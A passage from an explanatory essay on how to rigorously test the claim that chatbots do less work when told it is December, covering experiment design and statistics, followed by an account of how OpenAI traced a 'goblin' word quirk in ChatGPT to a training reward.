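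Two studies don't contradict each other just because one is significant and the other isn't. Suppose December answers are 20 tokens shorter in the first study and 12 tokens shorter in the second, each with a standard error of 10. The p-values are about 0.05 and 0.23, so one tester reports an effect and the other reports a failed replication. But the two estimates differ by only 8 tokens, and the standard error of that difference is 14, so the results agree well. Together they suggest a gap of about 16 tokens with a standard error of 7, which is stronger evidence for an effect than the first study alone.

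## How can a theory about a chatbot be tested properly?

The 2026 date studies didn't compare how much of a task the models finished in each month, so they can't show whether a current model leaves more work undone when it receives a December date. The experiment below could test this. It uses a publicly released model that testers can run themselves, so they can control everything it receives, including the date.

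### The claim and the outcome

The claim "Chatbots get lazy in December" is too vague to be proved wrong. A testable version is that a model completes a smaller share of the requested work, averaged over many tasks, when the system prompt gives a date in December than when it gives a date in another month.

The tester also decides beforehand how large a drop would matter, in this case 3 percentage points. If every task has ten parts, that means about one more missing part for every three answers.

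The main outcome is the share of the task completed. Each prompt asks for ten things that a program can check, such as ten rows of a table or ten functions that pass a test, and an answer with seven of them scores 70%. A placeholder counts as missing. Ma and Liu similarly counted how many of the requested parts an answer contained. Length is a secondary outcome because a shorter answer may still be complete.

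Testers need to label refusals separately from other answers. *LIFEBench* (2025), which tests whether models write as much as the user asks for, distinguishes a direct refusal, which contains almost nothing useful, from a "refusal with attempt", such as an outline with an explanation of why the full text would be too long. Testers also need a rule for answers that never end. When Zahran and colleagues ran the smaller gpt-oss on 96 prompts with detailed instructions, 28 answers never reached a final version, even with the ordinary date.

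The tester then publishes the plan before collecting any answers, as Belotti and colleagues did for their test of payments.

### The prompts and the dates

The experiment uses 100 unrelated tasks, including programming, translation, tables and lists. Lynch's coding request can be one of them. None of the tasks should mention a date or a season. A small trial run on other tasks shows whether this kind of task is hard enough, because the experiment can't detect a difference if the model always completes everything.

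| Line in the system prompt | Versions | Completions for each task |
|---|---|---|
| A date | 4 dates in each of 12 months, in 2 formats | 96 |
| A placebo | 4 lines for each of 12 neutral words, in 2 formats | 96 |
| Nothing | 1 | 8 |

That makes 200 completions for each task and 20,000 in all.

The four dates could be the 4th and 17th of each month in 2025 and the 9th and 22nd in 2026. Using the same days in every month keeps a difference between early and late dates from being mistaken for a difference between months. Using two years makes it less likely that December is always the month closest to the model's knowledge cutoff.

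The test uses two date formats, one with the month as a word ("17 December 2025") and one with it as a number ("2025-12-17"). If December answers are less complete only when the month is a word, the model may be responding to the word "December". If they are less complete in both formats, the model is probably responding to the month itself.

The placebo lines replace the month with a word such as "copper" or "marble", as in "Session label: 17 Copper 2025". They show how much twelve arbitrary words can change the results.

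Two further checks take little extra work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true difference, and includes changes that are known to have an effect. Here the tester can split the eight completions without a date into two groups of four and compare them. The tester can also add a few runs with the instruction "give only a short outline", which should produce a large drop. If the first comparison shows a clear difference, or the second doesn't, something is wrong with the scoring or the software.

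### Running the experiment

The tester fixes the model version and uses the model's normal temperature. Setting the temperature to 0 would make the answers repeatable, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so its chance of being right on each question becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the random variation within each question but triples the variance between questions.

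All 20,000 requests should run in random order. If the December requests ran together, a software change during that time could look like an effect of December.

The log must contain the complete text that the model received, including anything the software added. The templates that turn a request into a prompt handle dates differently. Llama's template has a setting for the date, but the templates for Mistral's model and IBM's Granite put the date in a default system prompt that disappears when the tester supplies another one. A tester who doesn't read the final text may send two dates, the wrong date or none. Zahran and colleagues found that a public leaderboard's saved prompts for Llama-3.2-3B gave the date as 26 July 2024, although the test ran on 27 September.

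The log should also record the software version and the batch size. In a small trial by Zahran and colleagues, a software update alone changed 10 of 32 answers, and a larger batch changed 28 of 32, even though the model always picked the most likely token.

Free tools can do much of this work. The first attempt to repeat Lynch's test used one of them, ChainForge. Another, lm-evaluation-harness, can send a fixed date, but it saves the full prompt only if the tester turns that option on. For the statistics, the Python library *evalci* (2026) can handle repeated answers to the same questions, using methods that are all decades old.

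### Comparing answers within each prompt

Some tasks are much harder than others, so the analysis starts by comparing each task with itself. For each task, the tester subtracts the average completion in the other eleven months from the average in December. The average of these 100 differences is the estimated effect. A task the model usually completes and one it usually abandons can show the same drop.

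For any conclusion about tasks in general, the sample is the set of tasks, not the set of completions. Suppose that repeated answers to one task have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that the true December effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the average effect is about 0.9 points, which gives the experiment 80% power to detect a drop of 2.5 points. If the tester used only 10 tasks and collected ten times as many completions for each, the standard error would be 1.75 points, and even unlimited completions couldn't bring it below 1.6.

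Miller measured how much grouping questions by passage affects the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for shared passages.

### The permutation test and the bootstrap

Suppose the model completes 2.2 points less in December than in the other months. A permutation test shows how often a gap that large would occur if the month made no difference. The computer shuffles the month labels among the 48 dates 9,999 times, so that four random dates become "December" each time, and recalculates the gap after each shuffle. If 29 of the shuffled gaps are at least as large as the real one, in either direction, the p-value is (29 + 1) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.003, where the added 1s count the real arrangement.

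All the answers for one date must stay together during the shuffle. Any date can change the answers slightly for reasons unrelated to its month. Shuffling the answers one by one would spread each date's effect across the months, making the shuffled gaps between months too small and December look more unusual than it is.

The bootstrap estimates how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. The computer draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some tasks appear two or three times, and about 37 don't appear. It calculates the December gap for this new set, keeping all the completions of each task, and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval, which in this example would run from about −3.9 to −0.5 points.

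Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, because the usual standard error formula works well. Here the formula gives nearly the same interval as the bootstrap. The bootstrap is more useful for measures with no simple formula, such as the median.

The December gap in task completion is the only main test, so it needs no correction. The four secondary tests cover answer length, the winter version of the theory, and each of the two date formats. These can be corrected with the Holm method, which Zahran and colleagues used for some of their results and which is less strict than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest of the four p-values with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the first two results are significant under Holm, but only the first is under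 Bonferroni.

### What the results would mean

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| December is low in both formats and stands out more than any placebo word does, and January is back to normal | Support for the holiday version |
| December, January and February are all low in the same way | Support for the winter version |
| Answers vary with the date, but December doesn't stand out from the other months or the placebo words | Sensitivity to dates or wording, not to the season |
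| The whole confidence interval for December lies between −3 and +3 points | No December effect large enough to matter |
| The interval includes both 0 and −3 | Undecided |

In the invented example, the interval of −3.9 to −0.5 excludes 0, so December probably lowers completion, but the drop may be smaller than the 3 points the tester chose. The tester also needs to compare the result with the placebo words. December's 2.2-point drop is unusual if each placebo word differs from the other eleven by no more than about 1.3 points, but not if "copper" lowers completion by 2.4 points.

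A result from one model can't settle the matter, even if its p-value is tiny, because December has a 1 in 12 chance of coming last by luck. With three models, the chance that December comes last in all of them falls to 1 in 1,728, if the names of the months affect each model in unrelated ways.

### Why a real effect still has several explanations

Suppose December came last in all three models. Several explanations would predict that result. The popular one is that the models learned from human writing that people do less before the holidays. December text might also be less detailed for some other reason, as Zaharia suggested, perhaps because it contains more brief announcements and lists. Or the short answers might come from fine-tuning, if the examples that happened to carry December dates were short.

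Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models might be sensitive to the date because developers keep the system prompt the same during fine-tuning, so any change to it easily disrupts the model. That could explain why dates matter, but not why December is the worst month in several models.

Repeating the same experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, because they all predict a drop in December. The tester needs cases where the explanations predict different results.

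If the model writes less in December because it imitates people, its answers should shorten as people's writing does when the holiday approaches. The tester could first measure the length of dated human writing, such as answers on a programming forum, for every day from mid-November to the end of January. If people write 2% less on 3 December and 10% less on 23 December, the model's shortfall should grow similarly between those dates and fade in January. This is a dose-response test, because it checks whether more of the supposed cause produces more of the effect. A drop that began abruptly on 1 December and ended on 31 December would better fit a response to the month's name. Measuring the human pattern first also keeps the tester from changing the prediction to fit the result.

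If the system prompt says the user is in Melbourne, the winter version predicts less complete answers from June to August, while the holiday version still predicts a drop in December. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that changing the user's location alone altered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by about as much as changing the date, so the tester should compare how scores change over the year in Melbourne and London, not just the average scores in the two cities. The prompt could also give the date in another calendar, such as the Iranian one, in which 17 December 2025 is 26 Azar 1404. A drop on that date would suggest that the word "December" isn't needed to cause it, but no drop would prove little, because the model might not convert the date.

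The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with the dates shuffled. If only the first wrote less in December, the link between dates and text in the training data would be the cause. But training large models twice is expensive, and a small model may not learn the same habits.

An easier test compares a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the version its developer fine-tuned for conversation. Juzek and Ward (2025) made this comparison in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* to study why chatbots overuse certain words. They had both versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue thousands of scientific abstracts, and "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the fine-tuned version's. A December drop already present in the base model would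 point to the original training text, while one that appeared only after fine-tuning would count against the popular explanation.

**Activations** are the numbers a model calculates as it processes a prompt, and researchers can change them while it runs. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that models represent the months in a circle, like the hours on a clock. Changing only this circular part in an early layer affected the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) used similar changes on questions such as which month comes four months after a given one.

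Someone testing the December theory could give the model a June date and replace its internal representation of June with that of December. If the answers became less complete, and an equally large random change had no such effect, the model's representation of the month would be the cause. That wouldn't show why December had this effect. To find out, the tester could look for a representation of holidays or time off that December activates, and block it. If the answers returned to normal length and completeness, that would support the popular explanation. Both studies examined questions about the calendar itself, so the model might not use its circular representation of the months when writing code.

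### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI used training evidence to explain a different quirk. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The obvious explanation was that the model had picked up a trend from the internet.

If so, OpenAI reasoned, mentions of goblins should have been spread fairly evenly across ChatGPT's answers. Instead, 66.7% of them came from users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of answers. On average, answers from that personality therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other answers.

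This doesn't rule out the internet explanation by itself, because the personality's system prompt asked for playful language, which might have led the model to mention goblins it had learned about online. The training records were better evidence. During training, a scoring system rewarded answers that suited the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared the scores of answers to the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to score higher.

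The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, so it didn't by itself explain why other users saw goblins too. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. It also found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. The company concluded that the use of these words had spread from one personality to the rest of the model, helped by training on text that earlier models had written.

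OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. That fits the idea that the habit had spread through the training data. Training the same model with and without the reward would have been a stronger test, but the company didn't report doing that.

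### What outsiders can't check

People outside OpenAI can count goblins in ChatGPT's answers, but they can't inspect the rewards, the training examples or the records of other users' conversations. For those, they have to rely on OpenAI's account, which includes only the figures the company chose to publish.

A test of the December theory on a closed model would face similar limits. Through an API, a tester could compare months, use placebo lines and run the requests in random order. But the provider might add the current date to every prompt, and the tester couldn't remove it. Running the experiment on one day would keep that hidden date the same for all requests, though the model might respond to the conflict between it and the date in the tester's prompt. The tester also couldn't examine the activations, compare the model with its base version or change its training data. The provider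 could withdraw the snapshot before anyone repeated the experiment.
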